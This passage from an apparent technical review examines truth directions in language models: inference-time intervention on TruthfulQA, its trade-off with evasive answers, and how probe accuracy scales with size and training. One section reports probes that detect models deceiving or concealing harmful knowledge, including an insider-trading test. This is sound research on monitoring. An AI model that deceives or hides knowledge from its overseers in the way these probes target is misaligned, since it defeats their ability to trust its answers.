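This test differs partly from Marks and Tegmark's. Their model judges a statement already in the prompt, while a model answering a question has to supply the fact itself, and a truth direction doesn't contain specific facts such as a person's name. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* proposes this explanation for its own negative result. Adding a direction for correct answers to small models' activations had similar effects to subtracting it, and both changed only a few answers, mostly the same borderline ones.

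The choice of domains may also explain why the general direction made answers worse. Ying and colleagues included sycophantic answers in its training data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A direction shared only by factual domains might do better. The domain-specific directions improved answers on SimpleQA, which was not part of their training data, so they must have some effect beyond their own datasets. But there is no evidence yet that the model uses the general direction, which covers every domain, to favor true answers.

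## Steering attention heads toward truthful answers

People usually ask language models open questions, which the models answer in their own words rather than with TRUE or FALSE. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tested whether a truth direction can make such answers more truthful. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), adds a vector to the outputs of a few attention heads each time the model generates a token.

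The researchers suspected that models often have the right answer available but fail to give it. In LLaMA-7B, probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy in answering questions. This comparison favors the probes because they can get about half the labels right by guessing, while a model that writes its own answers can't.

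### Questions that invite a false answer

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They span 38 categories, including conspiracies, stereotypes and history. Each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, plus a reference answer with a trusted source. One question is about what shape scholars used to think the Earth was, and the reference answer is that they thought it was round. For some questions the reference answer is "I have no comment", because anything more specific would be invented.

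In the free-answer part of the benchmark, the model writes an answer and two other language models judge it, one for truth and one for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that always declined to answer would score zero. In the multiple-choice part, researchers count how often the model assigns the highest probability to a true answer from the list.

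### The intervention step by step

1. Join each question to each of its answers, which gives 5,918 pairs with a label of true or false. Run every pair through the model and record the output of each attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and each one outputs 128 numbers.

2. Train a linear probe on each head with four-fifths of the pairs and test it on the rest. Many of the probes do no better than chance. The best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, is 83.3% accurate. A single probe on all the heads together reaches only 84.4%.

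3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.

4. For each of these heads, take the mean-difference direction θ between true and false answers, scaled to length 1. Then measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.

5. While the model writes an answer, change the output of each chosen head at every new token:

new output = old output + ασθ

The number α sets the strength of the push. Because the added vector never changes, it can be added permanently to the model's bias terms (constants that each layer already adds), so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

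Li and colleagues tried many settings on 81 of the questions and chose K = 48 and α = 15. The method therefore changes fewer than 5% of the heads, but it pushes each of them by 15 standard deviations. If a head's scores for true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means that the two averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. The push is then about 11 times that distance, and an even larger multiple in heads with less accurate probes.

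Steering pushes the chosen heads' outputs far outside their normal range. LLaMA-7B can still write sensible answers, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rises by about 38%.

### How much the answers improved

The table shows the scores before and after ITI, in percent. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions. The shares of informative answers come from dividing the main score by the share of true answers.

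| Model | Truth × informativeness | True | Informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Li and colleagues found the directions for LLaMA-7B using only 5% of the questions. For the other two models, they used half the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. Results improved in most question categories.

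Free-form answers improved much more than multiple-choice accuracy, which barely changed in LLaMA-7B. This mismatch suggests that ITI partly changes what kind of answer the model writes, since both scores should rise if ITI only made true answers more probable than false ones. However, multiple choice is a coarse measure, because a true answer can gain probability without becoming the most probable option.

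Putting solved examples in the prompt worked better than ITI for LLaMA-7B. These examples also came from 5% of the questions, and they raised the model's score to 49.5% without any change to the activations. Adding ITI to that prompt raised the score to 51.4%.

The choice of direction strongly affected the score. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, which used the best strength for each direction, the mean difference scored 42.3%, the probe weights 34.8%, a direction from contrast-consistent search 33.4% and a random direction 31.2%. This matches the earlier finding that the mean difference changes a model's truth judgments more than the weights of a good classifier do.

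The random direction is a weaker control than it seems. The push is proportional to σ, which is probably smaller along a random direction, so the same α moves the activations less. At α = 20, pushing along the random direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less than pushing along the mean difference did (a KL divergence of 0.02 versus 0.27). The experiment doesn't show what a random push with an equally large effect would do.

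### Does the improvement carry over to other questions?

Li and colleagues also applied the heads, directions and settings from TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are encouraging, given how poorly probes trained on TruthfulQA classify other datasets. The model can't have achieved them by declining to answer, because these tests don't offer that option.

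On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, however, the model only had to rank the true answer above one false answer that GPT-4 had written. Guessing would score 50%, and on Natural Questions ITI moved the model from slightly below that to slightly above it. Li and colleagues suggest that the gain on MMLU was larger because its questions resemble those in TruthfulQA.

Later tests on LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion parameters gave mixed results. In *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025), ITI raised the share of probability on true answers from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024), accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 38.5% with ITI. On two sets of science questions, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 40.3% on ARC and rose from 27.3% to 30.5% on OpenBookQA.

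### More truthful or more evasive?

A model can avoid all false statements by never giving a definite answer. When Li and colleagues increased the steering strength α, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and the main score first rose and then fell. They recommend a high α for users who care most about avoiding false answers and a lower one for users who also want helpful answers.

Evasion explains almost none of Alpaca's improvement. After ITI, 66.6% of its answers were true and about 98% were informative, so at least 64% were both. Before ITI, at most 32.7% were both. The share of true and informative answers therefore rose by at least 31 points.

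The same calculation gives a less favorable result for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Cheng and colleagues found that ITI raised the model's share of true answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but lowered its share of informative answers from 99.5% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both true and informative must therefore have risen by only 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 28 for truth alone. So at least about half of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers.

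*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports an even steeper trade-off for contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's next-word scores from the main model's. At higher strengths, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93% while the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the trade-off by steering only when an answer seems untruthful. After each new token, probes on 24 heads estimate the probability that the answer is untruthful. If it exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering. The method scored 80.6% on truth times informativeness, compared with 76.1% for ITI and 66.5% without steering. A version that uses mean activations instead of trained probes reached 83.9%, with 95% of answers informative.

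Without the deletion step, the score was 62.1%, worse than with no steering, so steering seems to come too late once the model has begun a false answer. Steering by a fixed amount after each alarm scored slightly higher on free answers (82.1%) than varying the amount with the estimated probability. The improvement over ITI therefore comes mainly from choosing when to steer.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also reports little loss of informativeness. Its method raised Llama-3-8B's main score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of answers informative. The trade-off thus results partly from steering equally strongly on every token and is not inevitable when using a truth direction.

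### The second direction

Li and colleagues trained a second probe on their best head and required its direction to be perpendicular to the first probe's. The second probe still did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction.

A second probe can beat chance even if the model encodes truth along a single line, so that conclusion doesn't follow from this result alone. In the earlier worked example, truth lay along one axis, but the best classifier pointed 36 degrees away from it to avoid an unrelated feature. The direction perpendicular to that classifier was still partly aligned with the truth axis and classified 61% of statements correctly.

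Better choices of heads and tokens improved multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA more than steering with additional directions did. Truth Forest, a successor to ITI, uses several perpendicular probes for each head. Hoscilowicz and colleagues list its accuracy as 39.3%, compared with 36.4% for ITI and 33.5% without steering. Their own method reached 50.2% with only one direction per head. It selects heads using probes with a hidden layer and averages activations over several tokens instead of using only the last.

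### Truth or a skeptical tone

Many TruthfulQA questions invite a misconception, so a model could also score higher by becoming more skeptical, without using more of its knowledge. The informativeness score would not reveal this, because an answer such as "No, that is a myth" counts as informative. Li and colleagues noticed no drastic change in the style of the answers, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

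Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *StyliTruth*, computed one mean-difference direction for truth and another for literary style in each attention head. The two directions overlapped more in heads where probes could detect both properties than in other heads. Steering along one direction therefore also moves the activation along the other.

Shen and colleagues then steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat toward the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. Without steering, 68% of its answers to a Chinese version of TruthfulQA were both true and informative. When they added both style and truth vectors without separating them, the figure fell to 32%. The full method, which first removes the style component from the truth directions, raised it to 50%.

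This shows that style and truth can interfere during steering, but the experiment involved literary style, not skepticism. A direct test would use questions whose true answer is surprising, so a skeptical tone would lower the score. The gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are some evidence that ITI does more than change the tone, since the model had to choose between two specific answers.

### Does the original method help newer models?

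Newer chat models leave less room for improvement. Sun found that, without any intervention, 61% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to TruthfulQA and 76% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's were both true and informative. LLaMA-7B and Alpaca had started at about 30%.

Several groups have since used ITI as a baseline. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) repeated the TruthfulQA test on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 scoring each answer. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used seven multiple-choice benchmarks and three chat models.

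*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tests whether models correct false premises in ordinary requests. In one request, the user asks for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. The experiment used 134 requests that Qwen3.5-9B had answered as if the false premise were true, even though it corrected the same error when given the false claim alone.

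| Model | Test | Without ITI | With ITI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA, truth only | 66.8% | 94.5% | Cheng and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA, truth only | 56.4% | 57.6% | Choi and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | 59% | 56% | Sun |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 61.3% | 59.0% | Miao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 73.2% | 70.4% | Miao and colleagues |
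| Qwen3.5-9B | Correcting false premises | 0% | 12.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Correcting false premises | 39.6% | 20.1% | Chen and colleagues |

The first two rows cover the same model and benchmark, but truthfulness rose by 28 points in one and by about 1 in the other. The two evaluations used different judges and may also have used different steering strengths. GPT-5.1 scored the unsteered model at 26% for informativeness, while Cheng and colleagues' judge, a model trained specifically for TruthfulQA, scored it at 99.5%. Sun likewise found that the same set of answers could score 59%, 70% or 83%, depending on the judge and its instructions. The size of ITI's benefit on this benchmark is therefore very uncertain.

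Sun's result for ITI comes from only 100 questions, so a three-point drop could easily be due to chance. Sun also tested only strengths (α) of 0.5, 1 and 5. If α has the same meaning as in the original method, these strengths are much lower than the original 15 and may have been too weak to show an effect.

The multiple-choice results are harder to dismiss. Across the 21 combinations of model and benchmark that Miao and colleagues tested, ITI never beat ordinary prompting with examples by more than 0.02 points and was often several points worse. Their own method, CORAL, uses a probe to estimate how far the model's probability for each answer is from the correct value, then adjusts that probability without changing the activations. This raised DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy on RACE, a reading test, from 55.7% to 73.1%. The activations thus contain useful information about which answer is correct,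 but ITI does not use it to improve the model's choices.

Given false premises, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 12.7% of the errors with ITI and 20.5% with a simple instruction to check facts. In a separate test, a random vector produced corrections in 10% of cases, so ITI's direction may account for little of its correction rate. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, ITI made the text more repetitive and cut accuracy on a set of exam questions from 21% to 10%, which suggests general damage to the model.

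Chen and colleagues had more success with a direction made for this task, the mean difference between Qwen3.5-9B's activations when it corrected an error and when it went along with one. Adding this direction raised the correction rate to 58.2%, but accuracy on the exam questions fell from 78% to 61%. A specific direction was also more useful than a general one for changing the model's answers in the SimpleQA experiments.

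In its original form, ITI does little for newer models and sometimes harms them. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by only about 1 point, compared with 25 for the selective steering of Cheng and colleagues. Prompting is a strong alternative to steering. When Sun had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reason before answering, the share of true and informative answers rose from 61% to 73%. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with several steering methods on instructions about the form of an answer, such as writing only in lowercase. Prompting worked better than every steering method in all three models.

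One weakness of ITI may be that it selects heads by the accuracy of their probes, on the assumption that these heads also control the output. Tiwari and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption, since they found that the features closest to a truth probe's direction were not the ones that most affected the model's answers.

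## How model size and training affect linear truth representations

The steering experiments used models that differ in age, maker and training as well as size, so they are weak evidence of how size alone affects a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark compared three models of one family, LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and concluded that probes generalize better in the larger models. The fifth premise extends this to capable models in general. For it to hold, accuracy has to rise and the directions for different datasets have to move closer together.

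### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

The number comparisons changed most visibly with size. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of principal components, these statements were grouped by wording in the 7B model, with one group for sentences containing "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text and large ones represent more abstract concepts, with features such as "close association" in between.

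The accuracies Garg lists show a smaller improvement than the plots do. A mass-mean probe trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model, so it went from labeling most statements incorrectly to doing no better than guessing.

The 70B model's plot and score are compatible. If a model represents truth and the order of the numbers about equally strongly, a probe trained on one kind of comparison performs at chance on the other, even though a shared truth direction exists.

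The two models must represent the comparisons differently. Better knowledge of numbers cannot explain the change from 0.07 to 0.55, because a score so far below chance means that the 13B model's activations already contained information about which comparisons were true.

Transfer from plain to negated city statements fell instead, from 0.75 to 0.37. These facts are easy for both models, so ignorance is again a poor explanation. The two transfers between opposites therefore show no consistent effect of size. The other two transfers Garg lists were already at 0.96 or above in the 13B model.

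Marks and Tegmark base their conclusion on accuracy averaged over all the test datasets, which also covers the 7B model. In that model, mass-mean probes transferred worse than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, unlike in the two larger models.

Part of any difference between sizes may also come from reading all three models at the full stop, which is not always the right place in the 70B model. (This does not explain the poor result on negated cities, because patching at the full stop did work for city statements.)

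### Better accuracy or better transfer

A rise in transfer accuracy can come from greater knowledge as well as from closer directions. To separate the two, one can compare a transferred probe with a probe trained on the test dataset itself:

share kept = (accuracy of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (accuracy of the dataset's own probe − 0.5)

Suppose that in a small model, a probe trained on the test dataset scores 0.75 and one transferred from another dataset scores 0.70, while in a large model they score 0.90 and 0.82. Transfer accuracy is 12 percentage points higher in the large model, but the transferred probe keeps 80% of the above-chance accuracy in both, so the directions are no better aligned. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on each test dataset as an upper limit, but their claim about size rests on average accuracies that aren't adjusted for that limit.

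Several of the transfer experiments described earlier tested two sizes of model from the same family. The table compares those results, with accuracy in the first three rows and AUROC in the last two.

| Family | Trained on → tested on | Smaller model | Larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 13B: 0.07 | 70B: 0.55 | Garg |
| LLaMA-2 | Cities → negated cities | 13B: 0.75 | 70B: 0.37 | Garg |
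| LLaMA-2-chat | 14 tasks → 3 unseen tasks | 7B: 0.71 | 13B: 0.74 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2 | Three benchmarks → another | 1B: 0.73 | 3B: 0.80 | Cho and colleagues |
| Qwen2 | Three benchmarks → another | 1.5B: 0.85 | 7B: 0.91 | Cho and colleagues |

Transfer improved in four of the five comparisons. The gains in the last three rows are 3 to 7 points, small enough that greater knowledge could account for all of them. Two sizes per family are also too few to establish a trend.

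### Twenty models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the effect of size much more thoroughly, using 20 base models from five families. They built more than a million statements from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, covering 37 relations such as birthplace and political party. They paired each true statement with a false one that ends with another subject's answer. For example, one pair places Bruce Darnell in the United States Army (true) and in the Marine Corps (false).

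The training data also excludes whole relations that appear in the test, such as who is married to whom. The results therefore measure transfer to new relations, although all the statements are short and affirmative.

Wu and Wei trained two kinds of linear probe. The single-layer probe is a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, so its weights are a truth direction in the usual sense. The all-layer probe combines the outputs of every layer, scores each token and takes the highest smoothed score. They report each probe's error, which is 1 minus its AUROC. For the all-layer probe on the seven Qwen2.5 models, with a million labelled statements, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The points lie close to the curve

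error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86, a reduction of 14%. The table gives the reduction for each family. The last column gives the error of the all-layer probe that each family's curve implies for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Models | Reduction per doubling, single layer | Reduction per doubling, all layers | Error at 8B, all layers |
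|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 18% | 14% | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 28% | 24% | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | 27% | 21% | 0.072 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 4% | 7% | 0.086 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 18% | 11% | 0.106 |

The error fell with size in every family and for both probes, which is far broader support than three LLaMA-2 models can provide. Comparing only two sizes can be unreliable, since the larger model had the higher error in one of the six pairs of neighboring Qwen2.5 models. Trends fitted to three neighboring sizes always showed the error falling, but their steepness varied almost threefold. The steepness stabilized only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

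Training matters as much as size. At 8 billion parameters, the curve for Qwen3.5 gives an error of 0.057, about the same as the 0.056 that Wu and Wei measured in Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times larger. They also found that a model's error falls as it continues training on ordinary text, even though its size stays the same.

Small models also need far more labelled statements. The error of the all-layer probe starts at 0.5 and falls toward its final value as the training data grow. The 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway there, and the 72B model needed 240. With 1,000 labels, the curves that Wu and Wei fitted put the error at about 0.46 for the smallest model and 0.14 for the largest, a gap of 0.32. With a million labels, the gap is only 0.12. Many truth probes use a few hundred or a few thousand statements, so some of what looks like a poor representation in a small model may be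 an undertrained probe. (The single-layer probe has fewer weights and approached its final error with fewer labels.)

### How much of the trend is knowledge?

Wu and Wei sampled subjects from all levels of fame to include facts that the models might not know. This makes the dataset hard enough to measure progress, but a larger model could do better on it just by knowing more of the facts.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts. The probe gives every true statement about a known fact a high score, every false one a low score, and all statements about unknown facts the same middle score. It then ranks a random true statement above a random false one unless both are about unknown facts, in which case it has to guess. Its error is

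(1 − k)² / 2

An error of 0.18 corresponds to k = 0.40, and an error of 0.056 to k = 0.67. If the smallest Qwen2.5 model had learned 40% of the facts and the largest 67%, that difference could explain the whole improvement, even if the truth direction were equally good in both.

A second dataset partly controls for this. Wu and Wei turned some of the facts into conversations in which a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect whether the claim was false. They used only facts that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct judged correctly in both their true and false versions, and they expected the larger models to know these facts too. The error still fell faster than on the plain statements, by 25% per doubling of parameters, and their curve drops from about 0.15 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 72 billion.

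This suggests that increasing model size does more than add known facts, but the control is weak. Only about one pair in eight passed the filter, fewer than the one in four that would pass if the model answered at random. The small model may have judged many of the claims that passed by how plausible they sounded. For example, one false claim places a member of an Indian regional party in the National Socialist German Workers' Party, which a model could reject without knowing anything about the person.

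None of the plain statements contains "not", so they also can't be used to distinguish truth from association. Wu and Wei's results are therefore strong evidence that truth becomes easier to decode from larger models, but weaker evidence that it becomes a more general concept.

### Size and the detection of deception

In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) found a similar trend for deception across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size. This is close to the gain on Wu and Wei's plain statements, where the curve for Qwen2.5 implies an increase of about 4 points between 7 and 70 billion parameters. However, deception is a different target from factual truth, because a model gives a deceptive answer despite having better information.

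The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.81, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between models. The choice of layer may explain some of the rest. Nordby and colleagues found that the best layer differs between models and tasks, and that the direction for deception rotates gradually from layer to layer. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on one where the model conceals harmful knowledge. The combined probe scored 0.91 on the second test, so if the 78% is a relative gain, the single-layer probe performed close to chance. When a comparison of model sizes uses only one layer per model, a lower score could therefore come from a worse choice of layer rather than a worse representation.

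### Why training might produce a truth direction

Base models learn only to predict text, without labels showing which statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that these models represent truth anyway because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that has detected the first falsehood can better predict the second.

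Earlier explanations relied on differences in style, such as those between formal encyclopedic prose and casual posts. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a model would still represent truth if style did not indicate which statements were true.

They checked whether false events cluster within articles in MAVEN-FACT, a set of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked how certain each event is. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were marked certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were spread at random.

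This is only indirect support, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that peace talks did not take place would add a "false" event without containing a false statement, so the clustering may come from articles about things that did not happen.

### How much the model gains

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language to isolate the effect. Each four-token text consists of two subject-attribute pairs, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes in a text are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A model can therefore use the first pair to tell whether the second attribute will be correct.

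If there are very many possible attributes, the benefit of using this information, averaged over texts, is the binary entropy of ρ:

gain = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

One bit is the loss from giving the correct next token a probability of ½. At ρ = 0.99, a model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99. Its loss is then 0.0145 bits on a true text. On a false text, it has only 0.01 left to divide among all the random attributes, which adds 6.64 bits to its loss. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits, which the model could avoid by using the first pair to tell whether the text is true. This gain is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. At ρ = 0.999 it is only 0.01 bits, so a model that trains almost entirely on true text gains little from tracking truth.

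### How one layer can detect a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues then analysed a model with a single layer and one attention head that averages information from all the tokens so far. Every token has its own coordinate as an input and another as a possible output, so its contributions are easy to follow. After training, the layer does two things:

1. For a subject, it subtracts the subject's input vector and adds the output vector of the attribute stored for it.

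2. For an attribute, it adds the input vector of the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute's own output vector.

The table shows the sum of these contributions when all the coefficients are 1. Output vectors are in italics.

| Text | From the subject | From the attribute | Sum | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | −France + *Paris* | +France − *Paris* | 0 | 0 |
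| France Rome | −France + *Paris* | +Italy − *Rome* | −France + Italy + *Paris* − *Rome* | 4 |

All the vectors cancel when the observed attribute matches the stored one; otherwise, four perpendicular unit vectors remain. The squared length of the false sum always exceeds that of the true sum by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the input coefficients and β₁ and β₂ are the output coefficients.

Activations for true and false texts can differ in length without any linear direction separating them. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", because both sums contain the same four contributions. Any linear score therefore gives the two true texts the same total as the two false ones, so no cutoff can place both true texts above both false ones.

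Normalization solves this problem because the model, like other language models, divides each vector by its length before using it. At the attribute's token, the vector also contains the token's own input vector and a marker for its position, both of length 1. Averaging over two tokens halves the sum in the table, which reduces its squared length from 4 to 1 for false texts. The total squared length is then 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a true text and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length reduces the position marker's coordinate from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true texts and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A cutoff of 0.64 on this coordinate separates the two, so truth now lies along a direction.

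After a true pair, the vector is shorter, so the same division leaves larger scores for the possible next tokens and more probability goes to the attribute stored for the second subject. After a false pair, the first subject's stored attribute remains in the sum and ties with the second subject's, which spreads the probability out. The model thus uses the truth of the first pair to predict the second, even though its training data has no label for "true".

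### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer models in which the token vectors and the attention could change freely. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. Training had two phases.

In the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the facts. It completed more than 99% of true texts correctly, but it was just as confident in the correct attribute after a false pair, when that confidence was misplaced. A linear probe could not yet separate true texts from false ones. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a truth direction emerged abruptly, and the model's misplaced confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time.

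The larger the share of true texts in the training data, the later the direction appeared. It still emerged at 99.9% true texts but not at 100%, which fits the calculation of the gain. In the simpler model with fixed attention, it appeared even at 100%. That model must average over all the tokens, so it needs nothing extra to compare subject and attribute. A model with trainable attention learns to ignore the first pair when every text is true, because the pair then contains nothing useful.

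The free models computed truth in a similar way to the simple one. Along the direction in which the token vectors varied most, a subject's vector was roughly the negative of its attribute's, so the two canceled in true texts. Probes performed at chance before normalization but succeeded after it.

The researchers then trained small models with two, five or nine layers on English sentences from CounterFact. They trained each model on one relation, such as where a person works, using pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false. The models again memorized first and developed a truth direction later, and by the end a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Clustered falsehoods are therefore enough to produce a truth direction in a more ordinary model. But the researchers built the clustering into the data, so the experiment doesn't establish that it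 causes the truth direction in models trained on natural text.

### Tests on Llama-3-8B and Pythia

If natural training has the same effect, an existing model should assign a lower probability to a true sentence when it follows false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

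The hypothesis predicts this result, but all the sentences are about languages, so the model could have learned from the prompt only that people and languages do not match in this text. That would not require a general representation of truth. A stricter test would use false sentences about geography followed by a true one about languages.

They also steered the model by adding the layer 11 mean-difference direction, multiplied by 3, to every token at that layer. The correct language usually became more probable, even when false sentences came before it. This is consistent with the idea that representing the context as false had made the right answer less likely. In Ying and colleagues' experiment on SimpleQA, by contrast, a general truth direction slightly lowered the odds of a correct answer. Here, the direction came from the same relation as the test, and there was a misleading context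 for the intervention to counteract. But the steered model was compared only with the unsteered model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a random vector of the same length would have changed the probabilities.

To look for the two phases in a larger model, the researchers tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They gave each version a statement after a context that was either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the statement correctly, how well a probe distinguished true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false context, measured as a difference in entropy.

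| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three measures rise together, so the phases are much less distinct than in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. The extra uncertainty still grows late in training, when correct completions rise only slowly. The late gains in AUROC are harder to interpret because AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. The researchers also found no evidence that normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia. Information about truth emerged gradually over many layers, so large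 models probably compute it in other ways too.

### From stored facts to a general direction

On this account, a model detects falsehood by comparing a statement with facts it has stored. Larger models and models trained for longer should therefore have clearer truth directions, because they know more. Unlike in the earlier calculation, knowledge would be part of the cause, so a researcher who controlled for it completely would remove some of the effect under study. But the account does not predict that the directions for different datasets will move closer together as models grow.

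In the artificial language used in these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that follows a subject most often in training. A misconception that people repeat more often than its correction would therefore count as true, so the mechanism would just as easily produce a direction for common belief.

The one-layer model also doesn't handle negation. It detects only whether a subject and an attribute match, so its mechanism is a good candidate for how models come to represent association, but not for how they combine association with "not" to represent truth.

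The largest gap in the evidence concerns transfer between relations. The artificial language has only one relation, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained each CounterFact model on a single relation, leaving generalization between them to later work. There are reasons to expect relations to share a truth direction to some extent. In the one-layer model, a mismatch changes the length of the vector and so shifts the same position coordinate, whatever the fact. And if a false claim about history makes a false claim about medicine more likely, a shared representation of truth would help prediction more than separate ones. Ravfogel and colleagues propose mixing many relations in the training data while keeping the truth of neighboring statements correlated. Training a probe on one of those relations and testing it on the others would show whether the model learns one direction for all of them or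 a separate one for each.
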